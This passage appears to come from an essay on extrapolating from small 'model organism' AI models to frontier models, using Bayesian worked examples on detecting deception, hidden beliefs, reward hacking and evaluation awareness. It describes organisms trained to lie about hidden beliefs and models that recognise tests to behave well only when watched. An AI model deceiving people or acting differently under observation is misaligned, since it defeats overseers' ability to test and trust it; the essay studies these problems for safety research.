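The last two rows combine the steps from X to A and from A to E. They would follow, for example, if A had a probability of 0.875 when X is true and 0.5 when X is false, and if the tests reported B 90 per cent of the time when it was there and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

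Before the experiment, P(M) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the small model shows B, the probability of X rises to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62, and P(M) rises to about 0.61. If the small model does not show B, P(M) falls to 0.44.

The developer could also train a copy of the frontier model in this way and test it directly. Suppose this test is positive with probability 0.9 if M is true and 0.2 if M is false.

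| Evidence | P(M) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| One small model shows B | 0.61 |
| Three independent small models show B | 0.70 |
| Ten independent small models show B | just under 0.80 |
| One positive direct test, no small models | 0.85 |
| One small model shows B, then a positive direct test | 0.87 |
| Ten small models show B, then a negative direct test | 0.33 |

Results from small models cannot raise P(M) above 0.80, however many models are tested, because they affect P(M) only through X. A single positive direct test raises it above 0.80, and a negative one outweighs ten small models that all showed B.

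The ceiling depends on how we word X, and the wording needs more care here than it did for black holes. Hawking's calculation already predicts radiation, and X only removes a reason to doubt it. No comparable theory predicts that this training produces B, so X has to include that claim. If X were only the claim that the two models respond alike, it would make B no more likely in either of them, and the formula for Delta would give zero. The small model could still be good evidence, though. Suppose X has a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0.55 in each model. Suppose also that the models certainly agree if X is true and are unrelated if it is false, and that the tests are perfect. A success then raises P(M) from 0.55 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.78. The formula gives the wrong answer here because M and E are no longer independent once we know X. Researchers who have good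 reason to expect agreement, but no idea whether B will appear, therefore need a different network from the one above.

### When researchers put the behaviour in

A constructed organism gives no confirmation of M. If researchers train a small model on examples of B until it shows B, then E is certain whether X is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and P(M) stays at 0.55 even with a hundred such organisms.

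Researchers can still learn from results they did not guarantee in advance. They might find that B took only a few hundred examples to instil, or that it spread to situations outside the training data. Those findings are evidence about how easily a model picks up B and how the model behaves afterwards. The developer still can't tell from them whether rewarding a model for passing tests would produce B in the first place.

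Natural organisms can have nearly the same problem. Suppose researchers try five versions of a realistic training set and report only that at least one of them produced B. If the attempts are independent and have the success rates above, the probability of at least one success is more than 0.999 when X is true and 0.97 when X is false. The report therefore raises P(M) by only 0.004, compared with 0.058 for a success in a single planned attempt. To judge a striking example of misbehaviour, readers need to know how many attempts came before it.

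### Whether a detection method would work

The same constructed organism becomes useful if we change the claim. Let M now be the proposition that a certain detection method works on the frontier model, meaning that it would reveal B if B were present. X is the proposition that the signal the method relies on does not depend on the differences between the organism and the frontier model. A is the proposition that the method works on the organism, and E is the result that it finds B there. Researchers know that the organism has B because they put it there, and the method could have failed to find it. With the same numbers as before, finding B again raises P(M) from 0.55 to 0.61.

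How much a result is worth depends on how hard the organism is.

| Organism | P(E given X) | P(E given ¬X) | P(M) after a success | P(M) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If the method finds B in an easy organism, we learn little, but if it fails there, we should lose a good deal of confidence in it. In a hard organism, success should raise our confidence a good deal and failure should lower it only a little, which is the reasoning behind worst-case organisms. However, it is difficult to know whether the organism one has built is easy or hard.

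Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the damage done by narrow training can make a model organism either easier or harder to read. They took 80 organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, and retrained each from the same starting model on pairs of better and worse answers. The original organisms scored 86 per cent as well as the undamaged model in conversation, and the retrained ones recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, one of the methods they tested, translates a model's internal activity into words. It improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. In 19 of the organisms built by Szablewski and colleagues, it also did better the closer an organism's general knowledge was to that of the original model (a correlation of 0.76). Damage therefore seems to have made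 these organisms harder to read.

But some organisms trained on artificial documents carried recognisable traces of their quirk in their internal activity, even on unrelated text. This makes the quirk unrealistically easy to find for methods that look for such traces. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose averaging the organism's parameters with those of the original model, with just enough weight on the organism that it still shows B. This better preserved the organism's abilities and normal style, and it should leave fewer accidental differences for X to cover.

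Organisms would still differ from many frontier models in having a natural point of comparison, the model they came from. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when a method could make that comparison. For many frontier models, nobody has a copy that is identical except for the unwanted behaviour, so a method that needs one could pass every test on organisms and then be unusable on the target.

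### Organisms that may not be lying

To evaluate a lie detector for AI models, researchers have to know what a model believes as well as what it does. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, whereas a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may be more like the dog, in which case a detector of strategic deception would be right not to flag it.

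This doubt weakens the evidence from failures more than the evidence from successes. Suppose there is an even chance that the middling organism is not really lying, and that the detector goes off 10 per cent of the time in that case. A failure now lowers P(M) to 0.52 instead of 0.44, while a success still raises it to 0.60.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. To try to address this doubt, they trained 13 organisms, with 27 billion parameters each, that state their hidden beliefs in their step-by-step reasoning. One of them believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

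They tested four detectors on these organisms and on 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that had only been told to lie. On the prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models. The three detectors that rely on internal activity or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on the trained organisms, where their median accuracy was 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies. Guessing would achieve 0.50.

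Detection of prompted lies did not get worse as models grew, so in that sense the results carried over from small models to large ones. But X also has to cover how the lying came about, and the detectors failed on lies that arose in other ways. Varying model size by a factor of 500 tests one part of X and leaves the others as doubtful as before.

The fourth detector, a model that reads the organism's reasoning, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, since they had kept only organisms whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. They see any such test as circular, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. The organisms therefore represent lies that can be detected somehow, and the most worrying lies in a frontier model may not be detectable.

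### Many organisms from one recipe

Researchers can produce many organisms, but those built by the same recipe are dependent sources. In the detection example, let A be the proposition that the method works on organisms built by a certain recipe. As before, A has probability 0.875 if X is true and 0.5 if X is false. Successes with organisms from that recipe, however many, can at most establish A, which would raise P(M) to 0.62, barely above the 0.61 reached with the first organism. One success with each of four independent recipes would raise it to 0.73.

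Real collections lie between these extremes. The 61 organisms of Szablewski and colleagues, for example, count as more than one source but far fewer than 61. The researchers advise testing each detection method on organisms built in many different ways and not treating the result from any single organism as meaningful by itself.

Different recipes may still rely on the same models, because many teams use a few large commercial models to write training examples and grade the results. If such a model writes in a recognisable style, a detection method could pick up that style in every organism, and the agreement between recipes would be an artefact of the shared model. Researchers could check for this by having different models, or people, write the examples for some of the organisms.

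### Frontier models and black holes as targets

Frontier models are much easier to study than black holes, but not for every claim.

| | Black hole | Current frontier model | Future frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source shares with it | Equations of the same form | Architecture, methods and much of the data | Probably the same, unless methods change |
| Direct test of the claim | None | Possible for common behaviour | None until someone builds it |
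| A look at the stages in between | None | Possible for its developer | None until someone builds it |
| A record of earlier extrapolations | None | Earlier models | Earlier models |

The last row may be the most important. No experiment on a fluid can correct a physicist's estimate of the gap between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X). But AI researchers can take behaviours already studied in small models and count how often the frontier models of the time showed them too. If the frontier model showed the behaviour in 14 of 20 cases where the small model had, and in 6 of 20 where the small model had not, the researchers would have measured the value of small-model evidence without guessing at X. The comparisons made so far, on emergent misalignment and reward hacking, suggest that the results would be mixed and differ between behaviours.

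Such a record applies to future models only if they resemble past ones in the relevant ways. It is likely to mislead when the behaviour depends on an ability that small models lack. For example, a model that cannot tell a test from real use has no way to behave well only during tests, so its good behaviour is almost no evidence about a model that can tell the difference. However, a future model is inaccessible only until it exists. Developers can then check the prediction and add the result to the record for the next model.

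Rare behaviour is hard to observe even in a current model. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only a 1 per cent chance of showing it. Researchers would need about three million conversations without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. A model organism that shows the behaviour often can help them find out what triggers it, so that they can look for those conditions in the frontier model. But they can't use the model organism to estimate how often the frontier model will encounter those conditions.

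It is even harder to test how a model behaves when unobserved. Suppose the frontier model has acquired B but often recognises when it is being tested directly, so that the probability of a positive result if M is true is 0.3 instead of 0.9. A negative result then lowers P(M) from 0.55 to only 0.52, instead of to 0.13. For such behaviour, a frontier model is more like a black hole, which is hard to test directly, than the ease of talking to it suggests, though its developer can still examine its internal activity and its records of real use.

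### Which account fits

Universality arguments are of limited use to AI researchers because the known regularities across model sizes mostly concern training settings and loss, and no theory establishes which differences between models are irrelevant to deception.

Material similarity is a better starting point. According to the philosophers Levy and Currie, biologists often base their extrapolations on shared ancestry, and small and large models from one developer have something like this in their data and methods. At present, outsiders often have to use models from another developer. *Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have to release small "analog" models, because safety methods developed on them carry over to large ones. If a small model had the same data and training recipe as its large relative, X would have to cover fewer differences.

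How similar two systems are depends on the scale at which we compare them. Evans and colleagues point out that two samples of carbon, such as diamond and graphite, can be the same type of material at the level of atoms but very different types when we consider how those atoms bond. Similarly, two copies of a pretrained model that are then trained differently can be the same type of system at one scale and different types at another.

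The account based on empirical types fits best, because the likeness it relies on is limited to particular experiments under particular conditions. The models that Cooney and colleagues told to lie might count as one type for some purposes, but that would not justify including models trained to lie in the same type. Researchers can also test a frontier model under ordinary conditions and use the small model to explore conditions they cannot easily reach in the frontier model, much as physicists use cold atoms to study superconducting arrays.

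The network fits frontier AI imperfectly because AI has no counterpart of quantum theory, which gives physicists a reason to extend their model of the array to untested conditions. AI researchers therefore have less justification for extrapolating from observed to unobserved behaviour.

Comparing causes is a partial substitute. Trott's essay *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes how scientists investigated whether aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in people. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but not in mice, and testing them on people would have been unethical. Scientists therefore compared how the three species break the poisons down. The second stage of this process, which makes the poisons harmless, is very effective in mice but not in rats or humans, so rats were the better guide.

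If a small model learned to recognise automated tests before it began to deceive users, a developer could check whether a frontier model has also learned to recognise them, even where the deception itself would be too rare to observe.

Researchers would first have to decide what counts as the same stage in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several possible criteria, including whether components do the same job, appear at the same point in training, or sit in the same place. He tracked components that attend to the previous word in models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size. They appeared after roughly the same amount of training in every size, although somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their position varied considerably more. The consistent timing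 is encouraging for a simple component useful to almost any language model, but nobody has shown the same regularity for whatever causes deception.
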